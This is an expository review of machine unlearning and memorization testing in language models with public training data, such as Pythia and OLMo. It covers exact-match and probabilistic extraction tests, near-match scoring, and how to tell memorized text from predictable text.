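# Unlearning memorized training text in language models whose training data is public

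## Open models, open training text and what unlearning is meant to do

Machine unlearning is the attempt to change an existing model so that it stops showing the effects of particular training data. In a language model, that data is often a passage the model recites. For example, given the first lines of a software licence or a famous novel, the model produces the next lines word for word. Researchers call this verbatim memorization when the model reproduces a sequence exactly because it trained on that sequence. Outsiders find it hard to confirm that cause in most commercial systems, because the developers don't release their training data. Much of the research therefore uses models whose training text is public, chiefly the Pythia and OLMo families. Researchers can look up a recited passage in the training text, try to stop the model from reciting it, and measure what remains.

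### Tokens, training and greedy decoding

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given a run of tokens, OLMo assigns each of the 50,280 tokens in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training feeds the model real text and adjusts its parameters (the numbers that produce those probabilities) so that the token that actually came next becomes a little more probable. The model can recite a passage once training has made each successive token probable enough, even though nothing in the procedure marks passages for storage.

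Under greedy decoding, the program repeatedly appends the most probable next token to the text, so the same prompt always gives the same output. Sampling instead draws each token at random according to the probabilities. Memorization tests usually use greedy decoding. The tester gives the model the opening tokens of a training sequence (the prefix) and compares the output with the tokens that followed in the data (the suffix). If the two match exactly, the sequence is extractable. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) used a prefix and a suffix of 32 tokens each.

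Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens) )

A model that gives the correct token a probability of one in ten at every step has a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. Anyone who edits a model to remove a passage needs a check such as perplexity on ordinary text, because a model too damaged to write English will also fail to reproduce the passage.

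### Pythia, OLMo and what open data makes checkable

The research group EleutherAI developed Pythia and trained it on a text collection called the Pile. *The Pile* (2021) describes 825 GiB of English from 22 sources. The compilers repeat some sources, so one full pass covers about 1,254 GiB, and a document that appears once in the raw files may appear several times in training.

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each size twice, once on the Pile and once on a copy with near-duplicate documents removed. Every model received its data in the same order. The team published that order, a script that rebuilds the exact contents of each training batch, and 154 checkpoints per model, which are copies of the parameters saved during training. After a cluster of early checkpoints, the rest come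 every 1,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens. A researcher can use the data order to find where a sequence first appeared in training, then compare checkpoints from before and after that point.

OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a later counterpart to Pythia. In *OLMo* (2024), Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues released models of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters with hundreds of checkpoints and, as with Pythia, enough information to reconstruct the order and batches of the training data. That data is Dolma, a three-trillion-token English corpus described in *Dolma* (2024). Web pages make up roughly four fifths of its tokens, and the rest is code, social media, scientific papers, public-domain books and encyclopedia text. The series has since reached *Olmo 3* (2025). Memorization researchers still use Pythia, although it is old and small by current standards. *Don't Forget! Decomposing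 the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) relies on its checkpoints, its open data and an existing exhaustive list of the sequences that each Pythia model memorized.

When a model's training corpus is public, researchers can check whether text the model reproduces was in it. In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) searched Dolma, OLMo-7B's training corpus, for passages the model reproduces. For Meta's Llama2-7B, whose corpus is not available, they had to search a substitute, SlimPajama. They acknowledge that a match there shows only that the model reproduces the text, not that the text was in its training set. A public corpus also lets researchers count how many times a passage occurs.

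Besides naturally memorized text, which a model picked up in its original training run, researchers work with injected text, which they add through further training to control what the model has seen. This control is of little use if the text was already in the pretraining data. *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports experiments on Pythia-2.8B and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, chosen partly because their open corpora let the researchers verify that their targets were missing from pretraining.

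Text in a public dataset was not necessarily used to train the model. The Pile holds 334 billion tokens by Pythia's count, but each Pythia model trained on about 300 billion, so the models that used the full Pile may not have seen about a tenth of it. Biderman and colleagues urge anyone studying the effect of the data to count with the published data loaders instead of the raw collection. The same caution applies to OLMo, which was trained on a two-trillion-token sample of Dolma.

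### One passage, three kinds of recall

Suppose that a local history newsletter contains these two sentences, and that the newsletter went into a model's training data:

> The lighthouse at Pellow Head first shone on 4 March 1911. That evening its keeper, Agnes Tolley, counted forty-one gulls on the gallery rail and wrote the number in the margin of the oil log.

Suppose also that the gulls appear nowhere else in the data, while a dozen almanacs and lists of lighthouses give the date.

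The prefix here is everything up to "counted". If the model reproduces the rest token for token, starting with "forty-one gulls on the gallery rail", that is exact continuation, the behaviour that extraction tests check for.

If asked to describe the lighthouse's first night, the model might write, "Beside the oil figures, Tolley noted that forty-one gulls had settled on the railing." This shares few sequences of words with the original, but it repeats details that can only have come from the newsletter. This is paraphrased recall, in which a model reproduces the specific content of a training passage in different words because it was trained on that passage. A vague sentence about a keeper watching seabirds would not qualify, since any model could invent it.

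The existing terminology is imprecise here. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) groups paraphrase and near-copying together as approximate memorization, and describes detecting it by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one string into another. Edit distance would catch a copy with a comma missing, but would very probably miss the rewritten sentence about the gulls.

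Finally, one can ask the model a direct question. When asked "When did the Pellow Head lighthouse first shine?", it correctly answers "4 March 1911", however the question is worded. This is factual knowledge, which the model would have learned from the almanacs even without the newsletter. "How many gulls did the keeper count?" looks similar, but only the newsletter supplies the answer. The form of a question therefore doesn't show where the model learned the answer. If the corpus is open, searching it for other documents that contain the answer provides some evidence.

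### Two aims under one name

Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) define the task formally in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*. A model is trained on a dataset D. The forget set is the part of D marked for removal, and the retain set is the rest. An unlearning algorithm should turn the model into one that behaves approximately like a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone.

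Unlearning can aim at data removal or at output suppression, which means stopping the model from producing certain text, regardless of what other information it retains. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue that these are fundamentally different goals under the same name, and that most unlearning methods for generative models pursue suppression. Such methods make unwanted output less likely by training the model further, editing its parameters or filtering what users see, but they guarantee nothing about what the parameters still encode. Hakimi and colleagues, for example, are explicit that they aim to suppress a given continuation and do not claim to remove the information behind it.

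Most demand for unlearning comes from privacy and copyright, where the choice of aim has legal weight. After the Delhi High Court recognised a right to be forgotten in May 2026, several experts doubted that developers could erase a person's data from a trained model and argued for preventing its disclosure instead, which amounts to output suppression, as Mishra reported in *Individual privacy gets into AI tangle* (2026). In copyright, a Munich court held in November 2025 that GPT-4 and GPT-4o infringed German authors' rights in song lyrics both by memorizing them and by displaying them. The court treated the parameters themselves as a reproduction, according to Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law*. On that reasoning, an output filter would leave the infringing copy in place. OpenAI has appealed and maintains that its models store no retrievable copies of their training data, according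 to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026). Courts disagree on the point. The Munich court has since ruled the same way against the music generator Suno, and The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) contrasts that decision with a British ruling in a case brought by the picture agency Getty.

### Why the retrained model is the standard

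A claim that data has been removed from a model is a claim about what the model would be like if it had never been trained on that data, and retraining without the data shows this directly. If the newsletter was never in the training data, it cannot have affected the parameters, so anything the retrained model can still do comes from something else. Without the retrained model for comparison, a correct "4 March 1911" after unlearning could be either a remnant of the newsletter or the ordinary effect of the almanacs.

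Unlearning is also meant to avoid retraining. A common estimate of the arithmetic operations needed to train a model is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For the largest Pythia model, that comes to about 2 × 10²² operations, and each new forget set would need its own run. Qiu and colleagues accept that full retraining is generally infeasible for large models, so they aim instead for a model that no longer memorizes content from the forget set and preserves everything else. This goal is easier to test, but it leaves unclear how to treat the date, which is in both the forget set and the retain set.

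Open models somewhat reduce the compute needed for retraining, because it can start from a saved checkpoint. To study bias, Biderman and colleagues reran the last 7% and the last 21% of Pythia's training with the grammatical gender of many pronouns changed. The same method could be used to restart from a checkpoint saved before the newsletter first appeared and continue training without it. The earlier checkpoint could also stand in for the retrained model with no further training, though it would lack all the other training that came after.

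Even full retraining removes only what someone put in the forget set, so a second copy of the newsletter on another website would keep the passage in the training data. Searching an open corpus will find exact copies, but rewritten ones are harder to find. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator. Its developers trained it only on images with Creative Commons licences, none of them unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it can still draw a recognisable Mickey, which it could have learned from people's holiday photographs. Bogen and colleagues also point out that training involves randomness, so two models trained on identical data can produce different outputs. An unlearned model can therefore be expected to match a retrained one only in its general behaviour, not token for token.

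### The same leftover, judged twice

In the Pellow Head example, suppose someone applies an unlearning method with the newsletter as the forget set. Given the prefix, the model now continues with something about ships in the bay. But when asked about the first night, it still writes that Tolley noted forty-one gulls beside the oil figures.

This succeeds if the aim was to stop the model from copying the newsletter's wording. That might well satisfy a publisher worried about copyright, which covers a text's expression but not its facts. It fails as data removal, because a model retrained without the newsletter would have no source for the forty-one gulls and could produce the number only by luck.

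The retrained model would still give the date as 4 March 1911, so a method that removed it would have removed too much. Exact wording can also legitimately survive. If the second sentence had been a stock formula from hundreds of keepers' logs, a model that never saw the newsletter might still complete it word for word. Data removal allows that completion, but output suppression has to prevent it.

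Suppression also needs a more precise target than "the passage". Suppose the newsletter had recorded Tolley's illness instead of her gulls, and a relative had asked for its removal. A paraphrase would disclose everything the relative wanted to keep private, so a method that blocked only the original wording would fail at suppression too.

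## Testing whether a model has memorized a sequence

An unlearning experiment starts with a list of passages that the model reproduces before editing. Without that list, a researcher can't tell whether the edit removed anything when the model later fails to reproduce a passage. The list depends on prompt length and on how closely the output has to match the original.

### The exact-match test on Pythia

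A string is k-extractable if it occurs in the training data and the model generates it when prompted with the k tokens that come before it. Biderman and colleagues illustrate this in their 2023 study of memorization in Pythia with the sentence "Their email address is me@alice.com". Counting words as tokens, "is me@alice.com" is extractable with k = 3 if the model generates it when prompted with "Their email address". Any such claim has to include the value of k, because longer prompts tend to bring out more memorized text, as *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2024) notes. For example, a model that doesn't reproduce a sequence from a 32-token prompt might do so from a 200-token prompt.

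Pythia's training data comes in sequences of 2,048 tokens. Biderman and colleagues ran their greedy test, with its 32-token prefix and 32-token suffix, on the first 64 tokens of each sequence and computed a memorization score:

score = (1/N) × Σ 1[ S(M+i) = G(M+i) ], summed over i = 1 to N

Here M is the length of the prefix and N is the length of the suffix. S is the training sequence and G is the generated one. The bracket equals 1 if S and G have the same token at that position and 0 otherwise. A sequence is extractable only if it scores 1, so a sequence with 31 of 32 tokens correct, which scores 0.97, is not extractable.

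The Pythia memorization test used only the first 64 tokens of each training sequence to save computation. Running text through a model takes about a third of the computation of training on it, so testing seven checkpoints on the whole training set would have taken more than twice as much computation as the training run itself. The 64-token limit reduces the text to about 3% of the total, but the test misses passages that begin later in a sequence, such as at the hundredth token. The Pythia lists are therefore exhaustive only for the openings of sequences. The 12-billion-parameter model memorized 1.62% of those openings, or about 2.4 million out of 146 million.

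Biderman and colleagues checked whether their choice of 32 matching tokens, which looks arbitrary, affected their results. They had expected the scores to follow a roughly exponential distribution, as if the model had a fixed chance of getting each successive token right. In that case, most sequences counted as memorized would have barely reached 32 tokens. Instead, they found a large spike at a score of 1, where all 32 tokens match, and took it as evidence that the typical memorized sequence continues well past the cut-off. When they required 64 tokens to match, their comparisons between models changed little.

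### Why each model needs its own list

Testing millions of sequences on a large model takes a lot of compute, so it would be easier to use a smaller model's list of memorized sequences. Biderman and colleagues measured how well that works by treating each smaller Pythia model's list as a prediction of the 12B model's list. Precision is the share of the smaller model's memorized sequences that the 12B model also memorized, and recall is the share of the 12B model's memorized sequences that appear on the smaller model's list.

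| Model supplying the list | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 70M | 95.6% | 19.7% |
| 410M | 94.0% | 40.1% |
| 1.4B | 92.6% | 55.4% |
| 2.8B | 90.9% | 65.8% |
| 6.9B | 88.4% | 79.5% |

The 12B model reproduces nearly every sequence that the 70M model does, but those sequences make up less than a fifth of what the 12B model reproduces. Even the 6.9B model's list is a poor substitute for the 12B model's own. About one in nine of its sequences isn't extractable from the 12B model, so an unlearning experiment on the 12B model would count those as forgotten before it began. The list would also omit a fifth of the sequences that the 12B model reproduces.

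Lists of memorized sequences also don't carry over well between checkpoints of the same model. Biderman and colleagues compared the finished 12B model with an early checkpoint, looking only at the 23 million sequences the checkpoint had trained on. The checkpoint had memorized half of the sequences that the finished model had memorized from this set, and about 8% of those the checkpoint had memorized were no longer extractable at the end of training. Even for a checkpoint at 126 million sequences, with most of the training done, that second figure was about 6%. A researcher who wants test cases for a particular set of parameters therefore has to run the extraction test on those parameters.

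### Scoring near misses

A model's output can be close to a passage without matching it exactly, and measures of closeness disagree about which outputs are close. Biderman and colleagues give invented examples using a score that counts only words in the same position as in the true text. In one, the true text after "The patient name is" reads "Jane Doe and she lives in the United States", and the model writes "John Doe and he lives in the United Kingdom". This scores 0.7, although the first name, sex and country are wrong. In another, the true text is "Billy Bob. They are on trial for tax fraud", and the model writes "Billy Bob. Are they really on trial for tax". This output reveals the defendant's name and most of the charge, but it scores only 0.3 because the words "on trial for tax" appear one position late and don't count.

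Edit distance handles the shift better because it counts insertions and deletions as well as substitutions. The patient example needs three token edits and the defendant example four, so their distances are now nearly equal. Edit distance still places the less revealing output closer to the original, because it gives a wrong name the same weight as any other wrong token.

The table below shows both measures for a 48-token suffix, assuming that no token occurs twice in the suffix and that none of the model's wrong tokens occur in it.

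| Output | Exact match | Position-by-position score | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect copy | Yes | 1.00 | 0 |
| One wrong token in the middle | No | 0.98 | 1 |
| One extra token at the start, then the correct text | No | 0.00 | 2 |
| Every fourth token wrong | No | 0.75 | 12 |
| First 36 tokens correct, then unrelated text | No | 0.75 | 12 |

The output with the extra token is a nearly complete copy, yet it gets the lowest possible score. In real text some tokens repeat, so the score would be slightly above zero. The output's edit distance is 2, because one edit deletes the extra token and another restores the final token that it pushed off the end.

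A tester could use a looser criterion and accept any output at least 75% similar to the suffix, where similarity is one minus the edit distance divided by the length. On 48 tokens that allows 12 edits, and every output in the table passes. This criterion catches the shifted copy, but it also treats the last two outputs alike, although one contains an unbroken run of 36 copied tokens and the other never copies more than three in a row. That difference would matter to a publisher. A loose match therefore reveals little about copying without a further measure, such as the length of the longest copied run.

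### What a stricter test does to a list

*Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) used a near-match criterion to collect a widely used set of Pythia test cases. The paper needed memorized sequences to study which parts of a model produce them. Using a 32-token prefix and a 48-token suffix, it first gave the model the true text before each suffix token and checked whether the model's most probable next token was correct. It kept sequences with at least 90% of the suffix tokens right. Because the model is always given the correct preceding text, an early mistake can't throw off everything after it, as it can in ordinary generation.

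Next they let the model generate the suffix with greedy decoding, and discarded any sequence whose output was more than 20 edits from the original. They counted edits in characters rather than tokens because a single token can hold several digits, and every digit matters in a sequence such as the decimals of pi. Finally, they removed near-duplicates and suffixes with fewer than 16 distinct tokens. This left 505 sequences each for Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B, both trained on the deduplicated Pile. They couldn't access the training corpus of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, and their criteria turned up very few memorized sequences in public corpora. They therefore looked for likely candidates, such as the signs of the zodiac and the MIT software licence, and ended up with 105 sequences.

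Sakarvadia and colleagues reused the Pythia sequences to compare unlearning methods. They had few alternatives because they knew of only three studies that had released memorized sequences for public models, and the files from one were corrupted. Their count omits the much longer lists from Biderman and colleagues. They tested whether the model, given the first 32 tokens of a sequence, reproduced the next 40 without error under greedy decoding. Only 270 of the 505 sequences for Pythia 2.8B passed (53.47%), compared with 451 of 505 for Pythia 6.9B (89.31%).

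Strictness probably accounts for much of the loss, but it doesn't obviously explain why the smaller model lost so many more sequences, since Chang and colleagues had applied the same criterion to both models. The two teams may also have tested different versions of the models. Sakarvadia and colleagues write only "Pythia", without specifying the deduplicated versions, and the code released by Chang and colleagues specifies a checkpoint marked "v0" for the 2.8B model but not for the 6.9B model. If the versions did differ, some sequences would have failed because the version tested had not memorized them, as happens with a list borrowed from another model.

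Before any unlearning, 235 of the 505 sequences for the 2.8B model already counted as not memorized, so the percentage still memorized afterwards should be compared with 53%, not 100%. The exact-match test is strict when researchers are choosing test cases, because it excludes sequences that the model reproduces only roughly. After unlearning it is lenient, because a single changed token in an otherwise perfect copy counts as successful removal. It therefore makes sense to choose the cases by exact match, and to report edit distance as well when measuring what remains.

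### Measuring the probability of recitation

All of these tests use one output per prompt. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) show in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* that this can miss memorized text. They gave Pythia 12B a 50-token prefix from its training data, and greedy decoding reproduced the first 36 tokens of the suffix. At the next position, the correct token was only the second most probable, so greedy decoding chose a different one and the text diverged from the original. If it had chosen the correct token there, it would have reproduced the rest of the suffix.

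People who use language models often sample tokens instead of always taking the most probable one. Top-k sampling, one such method, draws each token from only the k most probable. With k = 40, Pythia 12B produced the exact suffix with a probability of 16.2%, so a user would need about six attempts on average. The greedy output differed from the original by 16% in token edit distance, so the sequence would pass a 75% similarity test but count as not extractable under the exact greedy test.

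Probabilistic extraction measures this directly. The probability that the model generates a whole suffix is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p = P(token 1 | prefix) × P(token 2 | prefix, token 1) × … × P(last token | everything before it)

The tester can find p without generating any text, because running the true passage through the model once gives the probability of every token in it, adjusted for the sampling method. The tester then compares p with a threshold. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) uses 50-token suffixes and a threshold of 0.001, or one success in a thousand attempts.

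That threshold is strict for long suffixes, because a suffix's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A 50-token suffix reaches 0.001 only if the geometric mean of its token probabilities is at least about 0.87 (0.87⁵⁰ ≈ 0.001). At 0.9 per token, a 50-token suffix has a probability of about 0.005, and a 100-token suffix has a probability of about 0.00003. Ordinary text falls far below the threshold. If the model gave each correct token a probability of 0.1, a 50-token suffix would have a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰.

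Hayes and colleagues also use p to calculate the chance that a suffix appears at least once in n independent attempts. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For the suffix with p = 0.162, 14 attempts give a better than 90% chance of seeing it. At p = 0.001, a 90% chance takes about 2,300 attempts. Hayes and colleagues confirmed the calculation by generating 1,000 outputs for each of 250 Wikipedia passages with Pythia 6.9B.

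They then tested 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, a collection of business correspondence in the Pile. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from Pythia 2.8B, while sampling with an unlimited number of attempts could reach 9.04%. The figures for Pythia 12B were 3.07% and 16.07%. The two measures also ranked some models differently. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size also trained on the Pile, but a lower rate under sampling for any given number of attempts.

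Greedy decoding can also overstate what users are likely to see. Suppose the model gives every correct token in a 50-token suffix a probability of 0.6. Greedy decoding reproduces the suffix perfectly, because it always picks the most likely token. A user who samples will almost never see the suffix, since its probability is 0.6^50, or less than one in a hundred billion. For Pythia 2.8B, Hayes and colleagues found that sampling took about 17 attempts per passage to match the greedy rate, even though they required only a 50% chance of success.

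### Why a single greedy output is risky after unlearning

The difference between the two measures matters most after someone has tried to remove a passage. Suppose each token in a 50-token suffix has a probability of 0.99. The full suffix then has a probability of about 0.61, and greedy decoding reproduces it. Suppose an unlearning method then lowers the probability of one token to 0.30 and raises a competing token to 0.40, leaving the other 49 tokens unchanged. Greedy decoding now picks the competing token, so the passage counts as removed under the exact test. But the full suffix still has a probability of about 0.18, so someone who samples from the model will get the original text once in every five or six attempts on average.

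This example is arithmetic, not an experimental result, and Hayes and colleagues tested only unedited models. But their Pythia 12B case shows the same pattern: one token of the passage ranks second, and the rest is still memorized. A method trained to stop greedy recitation could easily produce more such cases. Reporting p before and after unlearning would reveal them and takes no more computation than the greedy test.

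### From sequences to whole books

A publisher can't tell from averages over many sequences how much of a particular book a model has memorized, so Cooper and colleagues measured p along the full length of 200 books in 14 models with downloadable parameters. The books came from Books3, a collection of pirated books that several of the models' developers are known to have used. Starting at the beginning of each book, they took a window of 100 tokens, used the first 50 as the prefix and the last 50 as the suffix, then moved the window forward by ten characters and repeated the test. *The Great Gatsby* gives about 27,000 windows.

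Pythia's data order is public, so a tester knows exactly where each training sequence began. For most of these models, nobody outside the developer knows how the book was divided up, and a window that starts in an unlucky place could miss memorized text. The windows therefore overlap heavily, because trying many starting points finds more of the memorized text.

Most of the models had memorized little of most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was an exception for some titles, and had memorized *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel almost entirely. Given only the opening words of the Harry Potter novel, it reproduced nearly the whole text without random sampling. An average over randomly chosen sequences would hide a case like this because the model barely recites many other books.

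Cooper and colleagues treat the 0.001 threshold as scientific evidence of memorization, but leave open whether copyright law should use the same threshold. If a copy appears once in thousands of attempts, the practical risk may be small. But they add that in later work they often obtained near-verbatim copies of suffixes with extraction probabilities close to the threshold in a single deterministic attempt. So a low probability of an exact copy is weak evidence that a close copy is hard to get.

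With a low threshold, some matches might also be due to chance. To check for this, Hayes and colleagues ran the same test on 10,000 spam emails that Pythia 2.8B had not trained on. With 500,000 attempts per passage, only 0.3% of the unseen emails had at least a 90% chance of being generated at least once, compared with 4.4% of the Enron passages. When the required chance was just 10%, virtually none of the unseen emails qualified until the number of attempts passed 50,000, which corresponds to a p of about two in a million. That is hundreds of times below the threshold that Cooper and colleagues use. Spam differs from business correspondence in other ways, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it makes chance an unlikely explanation for most matches at 0.001. Some matches could still be text that is easy to predict, such as a list of consecutive numbers. Raising the threshold wouldn't exclude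 such text, because a model can give it a high probability without having memorized it.

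## Telling memorized text from text the model could predict anyway

Extraction tests and a corpus search establish two facts about a sequence: it is in the training data, and the model produces it from its prefix. It's tempting to call such a sequence provably memorized. But memorization, as defined here, means that the model produces the text because it trained on it, and the argument for that needs one more premise:

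1. The sequence is in the training corpus.
2. The model produces the suffix exactly when given the prefix.
3. A model that had not trained on the sequence would not produce the suffix.
4. Therefore, training on the sequence caused the output.

Anyone with an open corpus can check the first two premises. The third concerns a model that usually doesn't exist, so people tend to support it by arguing that a run of 32 particular tokens is far too unlikely to arise by chance. Even if that's true, the model may have learned enough from the rest of the corpus to produce the sequence.

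### Number series, templates and licences

One sequence in the Pile is a table of integers in which each number is one higher than the number above it. A model that has learned to continue such patterns can produce the next rows without having seen them.

Templates work in a similar way. A genealogy website has a page for each surname, with the same questions about where the family came from and what its coat of arms looks like. If the prefix mentions the McSweeney family, a model trained on the Ragsdale page and others like it can fill in the new name.

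The text of a software licence is different, because no model could work it out from a pattern. Training on the licence did cause the recitation, but the corpus may hold thousands of copies, and deleting any one of them would make no difference, so the recitation can't be attributed to a particular document. A famous song or novel quoted across many websites raises the same problem.

An unlearning experiment can lead to the wrong conclusion if it uses sequences the model could predict without memorizing them, such as a table of integers. A model retrained without the table would still continue it, so a method that stops the model from doing so may only have damaged its ability to count.

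### How often memorized text occurs in training

In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) examined how common the sequences that Pythia memorizes are. They drew a million sequences from the deduplicated Pile. Given a prompt of 32 tokens or fewer, Pythia 6.9B reproduced at least 32 tokens in a row from about 9,000 of them. For 2,500 of these sequences, they picked 16 tokens from the reproduced part and counted how often those 16 tokens occurred in a sample of 10 million training examples.

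For 94% of the memorized sequences, the count was at least one in 5 million examples, or roughly 20 occurrences in one pass through the corpus of about 98 million examples. This figure may overstate how often whole passages recur, because 16 tokens can match a text that shares only a phrase.

The other 6%, or about 150 sequences, looked as if the model might have memorized them from very few occurrences. The team read them and sorted them into four types:

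| Type | Share | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | Fixed wording, with the variable part usually given in the prompt | Java code that repeats a variable name from the prompt |
| Variation | 21% | A common text with different spacing, punctuation or wording | A psalm with verse numbers in the running text |
| Induction | 17% | A series or a repeating pattern | Font file names numbered 12, 14, 16, 18 |
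| Composition | 8% | Common phrases combined by a rule that the prompt sets | A list that spells out medical abbreviations |

Some of these sequences were common texts that exact string matching had undercounted. Others were not memorized, because checkpoints from before they appeared in training could already produce them. The difference matters for unlearning, because a model that recites the psalm has memorized it from other copies, whereas a model that continues the font names may not have memorized anything.

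### What a single exposure does

A sequence that a model memorized from one occurrence would be hard to find by counting, so Huang and colleagues also tested single exposures. They took checkpoints of Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B from training step 80,000, put a new passage into the next batch and trained for another 200 steps. Every ten steps they prompted the model with pieces of the passage and recorded the longest run of following tokens that it produced correctly. They did this for 16 passages and for the same passages with their tokens shuffled.

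At its peak, the 6.9B model reproduced an average of 12 tokens of an ordinary passage with 128 sequences in a batch, with a spread of 3.7. Models reproduced about 5 tokens of a shuffled passage, regardless of model or batch size. The usual extraction test on Pythia requires 32 tokens.

The set-up made memorization easier than it is in real training. The learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters, was about twice Pythia's at that stage. Pythia's batches hold 1,024 sequences, so a single passage would have had less influence on each step in Pythia's training. The result is therefore strong evidence against verbatim memorization from one exposure in models of this size, but weaker evidence about much larger models, which memorize text from fewer copies.

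### Reciting, reconstructing and recollecting

*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) divides the published lists of sequences memorized by the deduplicated Pythia models into three categories. Recitation covers sequences with at least six copies in the corpus, such as licences and liturgy. Reconstruction covers sequences that repeat a short string or count upwards, which a model can produce perfectly even if they never appeared in training. Every other memorized sequence counts as recollection.

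Recitation accounts for most of the memorized sequences at every model size. Recollection grows fastest, from 4.49% of the total in the 70M model to 11.34% in the 12B model. The share of reconstruction barely changes, which suggests the smallest models already continue simple patterns nearly as well as the largest.

The 11.34% classed as recollection is whatever the other two rules leave over, so it doesn't measure how much text the model learned from a handful of exposures. The rule for reconstruction catches only repetition and counting, and Prashanth and colleagues report that recollected code consists largely of other kinds of template. Recollected prose is often legal or religious, and such texts tend to exist in many versions. But near-copies don't fully explain the category, because rare sequences with more near-matches in the corpus were no more likely to be memorized, and sometimes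 less likely. The team conjectures that the model learns the small differences between versions.

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* looks for a difference between recited and recollected text in how each training step affects the model's prediction of a given passage. The study measures this effect as the cosine of the angle between the direction in which the step moved the parameters and the direction that would most improve the prediction. A positive value means that the step improved the prediction, a negative value that it worsened it, and zero that it made no difference.

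The study compares 32 recited and 32 recollected sequences with two control groups of the same size, made up of sequences that occur about as often but that the model didn't memorize. It leaves out code and repeating sequences. When the researchers simulated a training step on each sequence in Pythia 1B, the alignment between a sequence and its own update was about 0.3 to 0.4 for recited text, 0.25 for recollected text and 0.18 for the controls. Updates from the rest of the training data worked against the recited sequences from step 256 onwards, but had almost no net effect on the recollected ones. Recited text therefore seems to need repetition because other training keeps erasing it, while recollected text can stay memorized with a few copies.

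In the same study, however, the model was already predicting the recollected sequences better than the controls by step 1,000, about 0.7% of the way through training. Each of these sequences has at most five copies. If the copies fall at random points in training, the chance that the model had seen any copy of a given sequence by then is about 3%. Most of the early advantage must therefore have come from something else, such as variants of the text or a familiar style. So even sequences that pass the extraction test, have few copies and follow no obvious pattern may be predictable partly because of other documents.

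### Text that a retrained model still completes

A corpus search for exact copies can also miss a passage that the model learned from altered copies. A researcher may then wrongly conclude that the model didn't learn the passage from its training data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) tested this by retraining models from scratch.

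Researchers trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They took the first 50 tokens of every document, gave the model 25 of them and checked whether it produced the other 25. The 1.6-billion-parameter model completed about 152,000 of these sequences. The researchers deleted every exact occurrence of those sequences from the data and trained a new model on what was left. The new model still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences word for word.

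The team searched the original data for near-copies of a few of these surviving sequences, chosen at random, and found some for each. Many were templates, including the surname pages. When the team used a stricter filter, removing every 50-token window that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a target, the retrained model completed only about 1% of the sequences, mostly patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. But this filter also discarded 31% of the training tokens, so it would be a drastic way to build a comparison model.

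Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the experiment in *Train Once, Answer All* with a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that they trained from scratch on 210 billion tokens. The model completed 74.4% of the test sequences verbatim, although none had appeared verbatim in its training data. The original experiment used a different model, corpus and amount of training, so the gap between 40% and 74.4% has no obvious single cause.

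Liu and colleagues also showed that a model can learn a text entirely from damaged copies. They chose passages too recent for the models to have seen and made 2,000 copies of each, replacing tokens at different positions with random ones. After further training on copies of one passage with about half the tokens replaced, a model with only 0.5 billion parameters could produce the original verbatim. An exact search of that training data would not find the passage, even though the training caused the model to produce it.

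Even a perfect data-removal method would leave the surviving 40% of recitations in place and so fail an extraction test on them.

### Comparing the model with one that never saw the text

Testing the third premise takes the least compute with Pythia's checkpoints. If a checkpoint from before a sequence first appeared can already produce it, exposure to that sequence was not necessary. If the checkpoint can't produce it, that is weaker evidence that exposure was necessary, because the checkpoint also lacks all the later training. The test also works badly for the passages that models memorize most often, because these tend to be repeated in the training data. When a passage has 20 copies at random points in training, the first appears after about 5% of training on average, and checkpoints from before then have learned little.

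The injection framework from Huang and colleagues separates memorized text from predictable text by comparing two models trained from the same checkpoint on the same stretch of the Pile. The control model gets the original data. For the treatment model, the researchers replace a few training examples at regular intervals with new passages. The rest of the training is the same, so if only the treatment model reproduces a passage, the injected text is the cause. They used 100 passages published after the Pile's cut-off date and searched the Pile to confirm that none shared more than 50 consecutive characters with it.

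A model can predict some tokens in a memorized passage without having memorized them. In an experiment with 160-million-parameter twin models, the control twin correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens that the treatment twin had memorized. Some of the passages were shuffled, so the share for ordinary prose may well be higher.

Predictability also seems to make text easier to memorize. In most comparisons, the models memorized longer stretches of ordinary passages than of shuffled ones, and later checkpoints memorized more than earlier ones. Random strings would therefore be poor stand-ins for the text that models usually reproduce, although they would give clear evidence of exposure.

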